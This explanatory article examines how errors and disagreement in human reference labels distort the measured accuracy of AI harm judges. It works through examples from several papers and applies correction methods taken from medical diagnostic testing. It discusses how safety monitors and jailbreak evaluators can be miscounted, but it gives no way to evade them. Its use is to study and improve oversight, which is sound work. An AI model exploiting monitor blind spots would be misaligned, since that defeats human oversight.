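# Human label errors in the validation of AI harm judges

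## What a harm judge is and how human labels are used to check it

A harm judge is an AI model that labels another model's output as harmful or not harmful. Most harm judges are large language models, either general ones that follow a written rubric or smaller ones trained for the task. The judge's input usually includes the user's request as well as the response. Its output is a yes or no, or a score that the developer converts to a label using a threshold. To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers compare a sample of its labels with human labels for the same outputs. The human labelers make mistakes, and they disagree with one another, sometimes for good reasons. The judge's measured accuracy therefore depends on labels whose own accuracy is often unknown.

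Much safety work depends on these verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses: benchmarking, where the judge scores responses to a fixed set of test prompts; automated red-teaming, where software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and the judge decides which ones worked; and online guardrails, which screen outputs in a live product. Developers' published safety figures can also depend on a judge. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI gave its model thousands of harmful queries in several languages and had another model grade whether the responses correctly refused. The main reported figure, the rate at which Grok answered queries it should have refused, is calculated from the grader's verdicts.

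The main reason to use a model as a judge is that it saves time and money. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, found that a language model with a single rubric matched or beat nonexpert human graders in several cases, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The comparison covered student essays and biology answers, with three nonexperts on each, but not harmfulness. The study also warns that human graders make errors and that their labels should be treated as a gold standard only with caution.

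At least in the neighboring field of text generation, researchers use language models as judges more often than they check those judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analyzed 3,334 papers from four language-technology conferences. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a language model as a judge, and only 16% compared the judge with human evaluation.

### From a sample to a two-by-two table

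To validate a judge, researchers have people label each output in a sample as harmful or not. They then score the judge's verdicts against these human labels, called reference labels. Each output falls into one of four cells, depending on the judge's verdict and the reference label.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives enough detail to fill in the cells. Its judge was GPT-4o-mini. Humans labeled 100 responses that the judge had marked unsafe and 100 that it had marked safe. They labeled 112 of the 200 unsafe and 88 safe. The judge had marked 13 responses safe that the humans labeled unsafe, and one response unsafe that they labeled safe.

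| | Human label: harmful | Human label: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Judge: not harmful | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

Two figures summarize such a table. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful outputs that a judge or labeler marks harmful, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly harmless outputs marked harmless. Subscripts distinguish the judge (Se_J, Sp_J) from the human labeler (Se_H, Sp_H). If the human labels above are all correct, the judge's sensitivity is 99/112, or 88%, and its specificity is 87/88, or 99%. Without that assumption, these are only the judge's *apparent* sensitivity and specificity, because a wrong human label puts an output in the wrong column and can make the judge look better or worse than it is.

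How the researcher drew the sample matters even with perfect labels. The design fixed the two row totals at 100 each, so percentages within a row carry over to a larger pool of outputs, but those within a column do not. Suppose the judge flags 100 outputs in a pool of 1,000. At the sample's rates, humans would label 99 of those harmful, along with 117 of the 900 that the judge passed. Sensitivity in that pool is 99/216, or 46%. The human-labeled harm rate, the share of all outputs that humans would label harmful, is 21.6%, more than double the judge's 10%. The paper describes its harm rates as "mild under-estimates", which is fair where the judge flags about half of the outputs but doubtful where flags are rare. However, the miss rate among passed responses may well be lower in a pool with less harm.

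Many papers skip both figures and report agreement. In the table above, judge and humans agree on 186 of 200 responses, or 93%. Some of that would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each labeled responses "harmful" at their usual rate but ignored the content. The judge flagged 50% of the responses and the humans 56%, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.56 + 0.50 × 0.44 = 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.93, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.86. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

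The correction for chance matters most when nearly all outputs carry the same label. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of Llama Guard, a safety judge from Meta, on responses from a small DeepSeek model. Agreement was 77%, but kappa was only 0.15, because two raters assigning labels at random, at the same rates, would have agreed about 73% of the time. Llama Guard flagged 60% of the responses that the humans considered harmless.

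Agreement and kappa don't show whether two raters err on the same outputs. That depends on whether their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that among outputs with the same true label, knowing that one rater erred gives no clue whether the other did. Suppose a human misses 10% of 1,000 truly harmful outputs and a judge misses 20%. If their errors are conditionally independent, both miss about 20 of the same outputs. If the outputs that fool people also tend to fool the judge, say because they contain coded slang that neither recognizes, both could miss as many as 100. The two-by-two table counts each shared miss as a correct verdict because the judge and the human both chose "not harmful".

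### Why a human label can be wrong or contested

Some labels are wrong because the labeler made a simple mistake, such as misreading the output or answering a different question from the one in the instructions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that many safety datasets contain both a user's prompt and a model's response but only one label. Even when the instructions ask about the response alone, annotators may label the whole exchange, and so can mark a proper refusal of a vile request as unsafe. Better training and quality control should prevent or catch many of these mistakes.

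Missing expertise is harder to fix, because a careful labeler can read the output twice and still get it wrong. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), two annotators sometimes disagreed because one of them did not know an obscure harmful term. Scientific content requires much more expertise. A chemistry answer may look alarming but omit a condition the procedure needs to work, and a layperson can't tell. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 173 high-risk scientific queries to three PhD candidates with knowledge of the field, who had to check facts and identify bottlenecks before scoring each answer. Each sample took 1.47 hours on average, plus 0.62 hours for each round of cross-review, which few labeling budgets can cover.

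The effort produced high agreement on the narrow question of how executable an answer was. The experts' ratings reached 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is read much like kappa and works for any number of raters. When the same experts gave the same answers a single score for overall harm, agreement fell to 0.57. The overall scale did not specify how to weigh a workable answer about a minor harm against an unworkable one about a severe harm, so each expert decided individually. Li and colleagues do not attribute the lower agreement to a lack of knowledge.

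Written safety policies contain many unclear rules. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves open whether quoting such language for educational purposes breaks the rule. Labels vary most for items near the edge of a policy. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark whose labels came from a language model, annotators received the relevant rule and decided whether each item violated it. Individual answers matched the dataset's label on 88% of the original queries but only 73% of the responses, which were deliberately placed near the policy boundary. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the language model, and the percentages alone don't show which.

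Finally, competent people who understand the rule may still disagree about what is harmful. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters score each response alike, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 (the usual minimum is 0.40). The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical approach. One put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and another cultural context. The differences between their ratings were also consistent in direction and as large as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. With only three raters, the study shows that such disagreement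 exists among experts but not how common it is.

Oesterling and colleagues concede that an unclear rule is hard to separate from a real difference in values, since rewording a rule often means choosing whose values it follows. They still want to distinguish the causes of disagreement because the remedies differ. A majority vote, the usual way to settle a disagreement, treats all the causes alike.

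### How researchers validate judges now

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), a paper on building safety benchmarks, used the standard procedure on a small scale to check its judge. Three experts independently labeled 100 conversations, each looking only at the model's final response. They gave identical labels on 91, and a majority vote settled the other nine. The judge matched the human label on all 91 unanimous conversations and on seven of the nine contested ones, for an accuracy of 98%. Nine contested cases are too few to show how well the judge does on hard ones. The experts and the judge also used the same rubric, which asked whether the response faithfully carried out the request. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from direct harm, so the judge could score 98% even if the rubric were a poor guide to harm.

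*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of safety judges at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is the largest recent effort of this kind. It uses 6,642 human labels. Its authors supplied 2,370 themselves and obtained 4,272 through the labeling company Labelbox, whose workers first had to pass a quiz of ten pre-labeled examples. Labelers scored each output from 1 to 5, with 3 and above counting as harmful. The paper's account of the labeling mentions neither a second label per output nor a procedure for settling disagreements. The authors reviewed 90 Labelbox assignments by hand and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-benign labels. If that rate held throughout, they would disagree with about 210 of the Labelbox labels.

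Two choices in the audit affect what its labels can show. Labelers graded whether the model complied, so code that would never run could still count as harmful. This removes most of the need for expertise, but it also gives "harmful" a different meaning from the one Li and colleagues' experts had to apply. Labelers also saw only outputs that an existing judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because labeling the rest would have spent the budget on obvious refusals. The bottom row of the two-by-two table is therefore empty for StrongREJECT, and the labels show how many of its flags were right but not how much harm it missed. Humans called 1,437 of the flagged outputs harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), though the paper prints these percentages the wrong way round.

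The number of human labels per output varies across validations. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 outputs. A subset received labels from more than one annotator, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels (adjudication). The judge's agreement with humans averaged a kappa of 0.64. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used six annotators and only 90 items, but every item got two independent labels, so the judge's agreement with humans can be compared with the humans' agreement with each other. The judge agreed with individual annotators at a kappa of 0.71, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.76.

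*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) checked its automated labels of compliance and refusal against only one person's labels of 105 responses. With a single label per response, nobody can estimate how often that person was wrong. *MHSafeEval* (2026), on mental-health counseling, sensibly had two domain experts judge items without seeing the judge's verdicts. It then excluded items on which either expert gave a neutral verdict, which are likely the hardest ones.

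Researchers disagree about how to handle reference labels that may be wrong, and the main positions come largely from work on medical tests, where the same problem arises. Some accept the human label as the standard and report how closely the judge agrees with it. Others try to build a better reference label by using more experts, more labels per output or a stricter review. A third group treats the true label as unknown and infers it statistically from the human and AI labels together. Others argue that an output can have more than one defensible label, so a validation should allow several correct answers.

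## How label errors distort the measured accuracy of a judge

Suppose a judge flags 90% of truly harmful outputs and passes 98% of truly harmless ones (Se_J = 0.90, Sp_J = 0.98). The people who label its validation sample mark 90% of harmful outputs harmful and 99% of harmless outputs harmless (Se_H = 0.90, Sp_H = 0.99). A researcher who treats their labels as correct will usually measure something other than 0.90 and 0.98 for the judge. The size and direction of the error depend on how much of the sample is harmful and on whether the humans and the judge tend to get the same outputs wrong.

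### When humans and judge err independently

Suppose the sample contains 10,000 outputs, half of them truly harmful, and the human and judge errors are independent given the true label. The humans correctly label 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful outputs and miss 500. The judge flags 90% of each group, or 4,050 of the outputs the humans caught and 450 of those they missed. The harmless outputs divide in the same proportions. The researcher sees only the last column of this table.

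| Human label | Judge's verdict | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 4,050 | 1 | 4,051 |
| Harmful | Not harmful | 450 | 49 | 499 |
| Not harmful | Harmful | 450 | 99 | 549 |
| Not harmful | Not harmful | 50 | 4,851 | 4,901 |

The humans labeled 4,550 outputs harmful, and the judge flagged 4,051 of them, for an apparent sensitivity of 0.89. It passed 4,901 of the 5,450 outputs that the humans labeled harmless, for an apparent specificity of 0.90. The apparent sensitivity is close to the true value, but the apparent false alarm rate is 10% when the true rate is 2%. Of the 549 apparent false alarms, 450 are harmful outputs that the judge caught and the humans missed.

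The same thing can happen in medicine. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that compared chest CT scans for COVID-19 with a single PCR test, which can miss early infections. The scans had an apparent sensitivity of 97% and an apparent specificity of only 25%. The researchers who ran the study acknowledged that PCR errors may have made the specificity look too low, since some patients with a suspicious scan and a negative PCR result may have been infected.

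For any harm rate θ, the two apparent values are:

apparent Se_J = [θ·Se_J·Se_H + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_J)(1 − Sp_H)] / [θ·Se_H + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_H)]

apparent Sp_J = [(1 − θ)·Sp_J·Sp_H + θ(1 − Se_J)(1 − Se_H)] / [(1 − θ)·Sp_H + θ(1 − Se_H)]

The numerator of the first formula adds the probabilities of the two ways in which the humans and the judge can both choose "harmful": both are right about a harmful output, or both are wrong about a harmless one. The denominator is the human-labeled harm rate r, which is 0.455 in the example. The second formula does the same for "not harmful". Sherwin (2022) derives both formulas for medical tests in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, using patient counts in place of θ.

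A rearrangement makes the direction of the bias clear. Let w be the share of the humans' "harmful" labels that are correct. Then:

apparent Se_J = w·Se_J + (1 − w)(1 − Sp_J)

The measured sensitivity is a weighted average of the judge's flag rate on harmful outputs (0.90) and its flag rate on harmless ones (0.02). As long as the judge flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, this average is below the true sensitivity whenever any "harmful" label is wrong. Specificity follows the same pattern. So if human and judge errors are independent, labeling mistakes can only make a useful judge look worse.

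How much worse depends heavily on θ, because w depends on θ. In the table below, only the share of outputs that are truly harmful changes, while the judge and the labelers stay the same as before.

| True harm rate | "Harmful" labels that are correct | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 82.6% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
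| 1% | 47.6% | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.29 | 0.98 |

In the bottom row, 500 of the 100,000 outputs are harmful. The humans correctly label 450 of them, but they also mislabel 1% of the 99,500 harmless outputs as harmful, which adds 995 false labels. More than two thirds of the 1,445 outputs labeled harmful are therefore harmless. The judge flags 405 of the 450 correctly labeled outputs but only about 20 of the 995 mislabeled ones, because it is usually right about harmless outputs. Its apparent sensitivity is 425/1,445, or 0.29. Of its 1,020 apparent misses, 975 are harmless outputs that it correctly passed.

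A developer who validated this judge on a half-harmful test set and again on a random sample of live traffic would see its apparent sensitivity fall from 0.89 to 0.29, and would probably conclude that the judge fails on real traffic, even though the judge had not changed. At a 0.5% harm rate, the humans would have to mislabel fewer than 3 in 10,000 harmless outputs for apparent sensitivity to be within five percentage points of the true value.

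Textbooks often recommend sensitivity and specificity because they don't depend on how common the condition is. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that this holds only if the reference labels are perfect. In one of Foody's simulations, 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, the classifier has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and the reference labels are right 90% of the time. The reference therefore labels 180 cases positive, half of them wrongly. Apparent sensitivity falls to 0.50, while apparent specificity, at 0.79, is almost correct. When positives are common, label errors distort specificity more, as they did in the half-harmful sample.

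Methods that correct for a judge's mistakes can also use these distorted values. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts a judge's raw score for its sensitivity and specificity, but estimates both from a calibration set whose human labels it takes as true. If those labels contain errors, both estimates will be wrong, and so will any harm rate calculated from them.

### When humans and judge make the same mistakes

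Under independence, the chance that humans and judge both catch a harmful output is the product Se_J·Se_H. If some outputs are hard for both, the chance is higher. Statisticians usually write the difference as a covariance, c:

P(both mark it harmful, given that it is harmful) = Se_J·Se_H + c

The judge and the humans each still catch 90% of harmful outputs, and only the overlap between their misses changes. In the half-harmful sample, a covariance of 0.05 raises the number of harmful outputs that both miss from 50 to 300, out of 5,000. The judge then misses 60% of the harmful outputs that the humans missed, but only about 4% of those they caught.

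Replacing Se_J·Se_H with Se_J·Se_H + c in the first formula gives an apparent sensitivity of 0.945, above the true value of 0.90. Apparent specificity also rises, from 0.90 to 0.945, because shared misses count as correct passes, but it remains below the true value of 0.98.

A covariance of 0.05 is less extreme than the judge's 60% miss rate may suggest. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the largest possible covariance as the lower of the two sensitivities minus their product. That is 0.09 here, and at that value the judge misses exactly the 500 outputs that the humans miss. The paper's simulations use the midpoint of the range, which would be 0.045 here, to represent moderate dependence.

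Much less than that is enough to reverse the bias. In the half-harmful sample, the two distortions cancel at a covariance of 0.0088, when the humans and the judge both miss 94 harmful outputs instead of 50. With any more overlap, the judge's sensitivity looks better than it is.

When harm is rare, apparent sensitivity depends less on shared misses and more on shared false alarms. At a harm rate of 0.5%, a covariance of 0.05 among harmful outputs only raises apparent sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.31. But if the judge also flags all 995 harmless outputs that the humans wrongly marked harmful, apparent sensitivity would be 1,400/1,445, or 0.97. These outputs might be alarming chemistry answers that don't work. The judge raises 1,990 false alarms in total, so they could include all 995 without changing its specificity. The same judge could therefore score anywhere from 0.29 to 0.97, depending on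 how many of the humans' false alarms it shares.

Foody simulated the extreme case, in which the classifier is wrong on every item that the reference gets wrong. The classifier with a true sensitivity of 0.80 then had an apparent sensitivity of 0.94 at 10% prevalence. Foody also tested a classifier no better than chance against a reference with 30% error of this kind. The classifier scored as high as 0.65 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Foody concludes that correlated errors inflate every accuracy measure in the study. With weaker correlation, some measures can still be too low, as specificity was in the example above.

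Researchers therefore can't tell whether a measured sensitivity is too high or too low unless they know whether the judge and the human labelers make the same errors. How many errors they share has to be measured.

### Correcting for known human error rates

If the researcher knows Se_H and Sp_H, and errors are independent, the researcher can work backward from the human labels to estimate how many outputs are truly harmful. In the half-harmful sample, the judge flagged 4,600 outputs, and the humans labeled 4,051 of them harmful. If x of the 4,600 are truly harmful, the humans should have labeled 0.90x + 0.01(4,600 − x) of them harmful. Setting this equal to 4,051 gives x = 4,500. The judge passed the other 5,400 outputs, and the humans labeled 499 of those harmful. The same calculation gives 500 truly harmful outputs in that group.

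The sample therefore contains 5,000 harmful outputs, of which the judge flagged 4,500, so Se_J is 0.90. It also contains 5,000 harmless outputs, of which the judge passed 4,900, so Sp_J is 0.98. The calculation requires independence because it applies the same human error rates to the outputs the judge flagged and those it passed.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the correction for an AI judge in matrix form. Written out in the terms used here, it is a pair of equations:

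P(both mark harmful) = Se_H·[θ·Se_J] + (1 − Sp_H)·[(1 − θ)(1 − Sp_J)]

P(only the judge marks harmful) = (1 − Se_H)·[θ·Se_J] + Sp_H·[(1 − θ)(1 − Sp_J)]

The researcher observes the left-hand sides, 0.4051 and 0.0549 in the example, and solves for the two quantities in square brackets, which are 0.45 and 0.01. The harm rate comes from the human labels alone, as θ = (r − (1 − Sp_H)) / (Se_H + Sp_H − 1), or 0.445/0.89 = 0.50. Dividing 0.45 by θ gives a sensitivity of 0.90, and dividing 0.01 by 1 − θ, also 0.50, gives a false-alarm rate of 2%. The equations have a single solution unless the human labels carry no information. Choi and colleagues derive this for judges that assess whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful. They don't test it on noisy labels, since their experiments use multiple-choice questions with known answers.

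The correction is much older than AI judges. Gart and Buck published a version in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues an equivalent one in 1981. Sherwin, who works at GE HealthCare, derived it again because the earlier papers didn't give enough detail to check their derivations. Let q be the share of outputs that the judge flags, j the share that only the judge marks harmful, and h the share that only the humans mark harmful. Then:

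Se_J = (Sp_H·q − j) / (r − (1 − Sp_H))

Sp_J = (Se_H·(1 − q) − h) / (Se_H − r)

Suppose the researcher has the human error rates slightly wrong and believes Se_H is 0.95 when it is really 0.90. Estimated sensitivity remains 0.90, because Se_H doesn't appear in the first formula, but estimated specificity drops from 0.98 to 0.94, which triples the judge's estimated false-alarm rate. If the researcher instead believes Se_H is 0.85, estimated specificity is 1.04, which is impossible.

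When harm is rare, small errors in Sp_H distort the estimate far more. At a harm rate of 0.5%, the researcher must know Sp_H almost exactly. If the researcher uses the true Sp_H of 0.99, the formula returns the correct sensitivity of 0.90, but it returns 0.44 with 0.995 and about −7 with 0.985. The last result is negative because the researcher expects 1,500 false "harmful" labels in a sample that has only 1,445 "harmful" labels in total.

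Sherwin's example shows how much the assumed rates matter in a small study. A reference test labels 50 of 110 patients positive, and the new test has an apparent sensitivity of 0.76 and an apparent specificity of 0.80. If the reference test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the new test's corrected sensitivity and specificity are 0.91 and 0.86. If the reference test's rates are 0.75 and 0.90 instead, the corrected values are 0.85 and 1.00. Sherwin's formula actually gives 1.015 for that last figure, which is slightly above the maximum possible value of 1.

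Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested the correction by simulation. They drew 200 random samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000 patients. The reference was better than the new test in some simulations, worse in others, and equally good in the rest. With independent errors and known error rates, Staquet's method gave accurate results in all three situations. They recommend samples of more than 200 patients when the new test may be better than the reference, which is a real possibility for a harm judge.

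The same comparison found that a method by Brenner was less accurate than no correction at all. Sherwin suspects that Brenner's equations calculate apparent values from true ones, and that the comparison mistakenly used them to do the reverse. The algebra supports this. The formula that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues attribute to Brenner has the same form as the formula for apparent sensitivity, but they enter the measured values where the true ones belong, which distorts the result a second time. In the half-harmful example, this would turn measured values of 0.89 and 0.90 into 0.88 and 0.84, even further from the true values of 0.90 and 0.98. The poor result is therefore not good evidence against Brenner's work.

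Impossible estimates also turned up in real data. One dataset compared two fluorescence devices for detecting tooth decay against a dentist's visual inspection, which found deep decay in 21 of 407 teeth. At the inspection's assumed specificity of 0.995, about two of those 21 labels should be wrong, and a device with independent errors should usually not flag those two teeth. One device flagged all 21, so its corrected sensitivity was 1.09, above the maximum of 1. The other flagged 20, and its corrected sensitivity was 1.04.

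For early decay, the inspection labeled 92% of teeth positive, but its assumed sensitivity was 0.796. A test with the assumed error rates would label at most about 80% positive on average, whatever the true prevalence. The correction therefore gave an estimated prevalence of 120%. The assumed rates were probably wrong for these teeth or this examiner.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that such results are a risk when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. Many harm judges are used at prevalences well below 10%. In the study's simulations at 1% prevalence, the average estimated sensitivity was above five trillion. The formula divides by the number of positive labels left after subtracting the expected false ones, and this number can be very close to zero in a small sample with few real positives.

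Dependence is a more serious problem because a larger sample doesn't help. When Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated covariances of 0.05 among both diseased and healthy patients, every method performed poorly. In the half-harmful example, with a covariance of 0.05 among harmful outputs, the measured sensitivity is already too high at 0.945. Correcting it with exactly the right human error rates raises it to 0.956, further from the true 0.90. The corrected specificity is 1.04, which is impossible because specificity can't exceed 1.

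The impossible value at least suggests that an assumption has failed, while 0.956 looks plausible. But an impossible value doesn't prove that errors are shared, since Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also obtained impossible values with independent errors.

A correction can drop the independence assumption and give a range instead of a single value. Of the seven correction methods that Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) reviewed in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, one by Emerson and colleagues gives an upper and a lower bound. Counting is enough to find simple bounds for the half-harmful example. The human error rates imply that 4,500 of the 4,550 "harmful" labels are correct and that 500 of the 5,450 "not harmful" labels are wrong.

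The judge flagged 4,051 outputs in the first group. At most 50 of those are harmless, so between 4,001 and 4,051 are harmful. It flagged 549 in the second group, which could include anywhere from none to all 500 of that group's harmful outputs. The judge therefore caught between 4,001 and 4,551 of the 5,000 harmful outputs, which puts its sensitivity between 0.80 and 0.91 and its specificity between 0.88 and 0.99. Most of the width of these ranges comes from the 500 harmful outputs that the humans missed, because the table doesn't show how many of them the judge caught. The bounds depend on the human error rates being right, and they ignore sampling error.

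### Where the human error rates come from

A two-by-two table contains three independent numbers, since the fourth cell follows from the total. If the judge's errors are independent of the humans' errors, there are five unknowns: the harm rate, two error rates for the judge and two for the humans. Knowing the human error rates reduces the unknowns to three, which is why the correction works. If the errors are correlated, there are two more unknowns, a covariance for harmful outputs and another for harmless ones. As Choi and colleagues note, a single noisy label per output generally isn't enough to determine a model's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the labelers are. The missing information has to come from measured error rates or from further assumptions in a statistical model.

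The most direct way to estimate Se_H and Sp_H is to have more careful reviewers settle the true labels for some of the outputs, then count the original labelers' mistakes. This works only if the reviewers' own labels are nearly perfect, and it takes many outputs. If 100 truly harmful outputs yield an estimated Se_H of 0.90, the margin of error is about six points either way, and a five-point mistake was enough to move the judge's specificity from 0.98 to 0.94 or to an impossible 1.04. For Sp_H, reviewing 1,000 harmless outputs leaves a margin of about 0.6 points, which is too imprecise to be useful at a harm rate of 0.5%. Choi and colleagues similarly argue that, for overall accuracy, labeling more outputs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from not knowing how reliable the labelers are.

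Medical researchers often borrow error rates from earlier studies. One dataset in the 2021 comparison came from a study that compared tests of anal cell samples from patients with HIV against biopsy. The researchers took the biopsy's sensitivity (0.74) and specificity (0.91) from an earlier paper in a gynecological journal. Correcting with these rates raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89. Borrowing would be riskier for harm labels, because human accuracy depends on the policy, the subject and how borderline the outputs are.

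The easiest way to estimate label error is from the agreement between two labelers, which many validations already report. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), five experts from the red team of FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, provided 600 labels to validate a jailbreak evaluator. They added second labels only to measure agreement, which was 0.80 by Cohen's kappa.

We can convert a kappa into an error rate if we assume that both labelers make independent mistakes at the same rate e on both harmful and harmless outputs. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If each marks 43% of outputs harmful, chance agreement is 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51. A kappa of 0.80 then means that they disagree on 0.20 × 0.49, or 9.8%, of outputs. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.098 gives e = 0.052, so each labeler is wrong on about 5% of outputs.

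When nearly all labels are the same, raters can have a low kappa even if they make few errors. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters checked whether responses were coherent, and almost all were. The raters agreed on 85.2% of the responses but had a kappa of only 0.24. Under the assumptions above, each rater was wrong about 8% of the time.

The same raters also checked whether responses complied with harmful requests. They agreed on 89% and had a kappa of 0.80, which implies an error rate of about 6% each. The researchers compared a judge with the raters' consensus on 97 items and found five that the judge called compliant and both raters called safe, and none with the reverse disagreement. They concluded that the judge overcounts successful attacks. This is reasonable if the raters' errors are independent, because both would be wrong on only about 0.3% of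 items, or a third of one item in 97. But if the raters tend to miss the same things, some of the five could be real compliance that only the judge labeled correctly. The raters worked separately and in different orders, which prevents them from copying each other, but they could still both misjudge the same subtle answer.

Equal error rates on harmful and harmless outputs are also a strong assumption. A kappa of 0.80 with 43% positive labels fits labelers who mislabel 5% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. It equally fits labelers who mislabel 11% of harmful outputs and no harmless ones, or 9% of harmless outputs and no harmful ones. The correction needs both error rates, and agreement alone doesn't determine them.

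If two labelers like those in the running example each labeled the half-harmful sample, their kappa would be 0.80, with 45.5% of labels positive. A researcher who assumed equal error rates would conclude that Se_H and Sp_H are both about 0.95, when they are really 0.90 and 0.99. Correcting the judge's measured accuracy with these estimates moves its specificity from 0.90 to 0.94, closer to the true 0.98, but moves its sensitivity from 0.89, which was nearly right, to 0.95, which is five points too high.

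Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, use this kind of reasoning to correct the measured accuracy of medical tests that an expert has to read. A brain-wave recording (EEG) can be wrong because the recording is poor or because the reader misinterprets it, and the reference test may have both problems too. They assume that readers are equally accurate on normal and abnormal cases, and use kappa and the prevalence to work out how often readers err. They then combine this error rate with the assumed accuracy of the reference test to solve for the accuracy of the test itself.

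One study compared two kinds of EEG in emergency patients with altered mental status. One specialist read each patient's EEG with full access to the medical record, and this reading served as the reference. Others later read the EEG without that information. If the reference was perfect apart from reader error, the second kind of EEG had an estimated sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.64. If the reference had a sensitivity of only 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimates rose to 0.98 and 0.81. Kappa accounts for how consistently the experts read the recordings, but the researcher still has to get the accuracy of the reference from another source.

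Omurtag and Fenton also describe a situation in which the method fails. Suppose that every reader gets the same cases right and the same cases wrong, among both abnormal and normal cases. The readers then agree perfectly, and kappa is 1, but their accuracy could have any value. Omurtag and Fenton note that this may happen especially when a deterministic algorithm classifies the cases. In harm labeling, if 10% of harmful outputs use slang that no labeler knows and the labelers make no other mistakes, kappa is 1 and Se_H is 0.90. When labelers tend to make the same mistakes, the error rate inferred from kappa is therefore a minimum.

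Written instructions can produce the same effect. The labelers for *AI Security Leaderboard* had to mark a response "not jailbroken" if it gave real help with a harmful task other than the one the attacker wanted. This rule makes sense for measuring whether attacks succeed. But if another researcher reused the labels to validate a harm judge, every labeler who followed the instructions would be wrong on the same outputs, and the kappa of 0.80 would not reflect those errors.

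## Taking the human label as the standard and reporting agreement

The calculations so far assume that each output is either harmful or not, whatever the labelers decide. One way to deal with label errors is to drop that assumption. A harm policy is a written rule that gets its practical meaning from the trained reviewers who apply it. If an output violates the policy whenever those reviewers would mark it as a violation, the reviewers as a group can't be wrong about it. The developer then needs to know the human-labeled harm rate r, and a good judge predicts the reviewers' decisions.

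This view is also more practical, because estimating r requires only a random sample of outputs and the usual labeling process. Estimating the true harm rate θ requires human error rates, which few researchers have measured, and small mistakes in those rates can produce impossible values, such as the sensitivity of −7 in the last section.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, treat the human label as the standard for tasks such as rating the quality of a response. Anyone can check whether code runs or a math answer is correct, but they argue that human judgment defines the correct label in many other applications. They think a model's evaluation should depend on the signal that annotators share rather than the variation between them, and they don't conclude that every individual label is correct.

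### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews new diagnostic tests. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. If no reference standard exists and experts can't construct one, it recommends that the manufacturer do the same arithmetic but call the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement.

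In the GPT-4o-mini validation from the first section, the judge's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 99% would be called positive and negative percent agreement, names that don't imply the humans were right. The FDA also asks for the full two-by-two table, a description of the comparison method, confidence intervals and a clear statement of which test is compared with which. The direction of comparison matters because humans marked 99% of the judge's flags harmful, while the judge flagged only 88% of what humans marked harmful.

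The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement or kappa alone. In one of its examples, two tests each agree with an older test on 96.5% of 572 patients, but one has a positive percent agreement of 68% and the other 98%. Overall agreement and positive percent agreement differ even more for the harm judge in the last section's rarest case, where 0.5% of outputs are truly harmful. The judge and humans agree on 97% of all outputs, but positive percent agreement is 29%.

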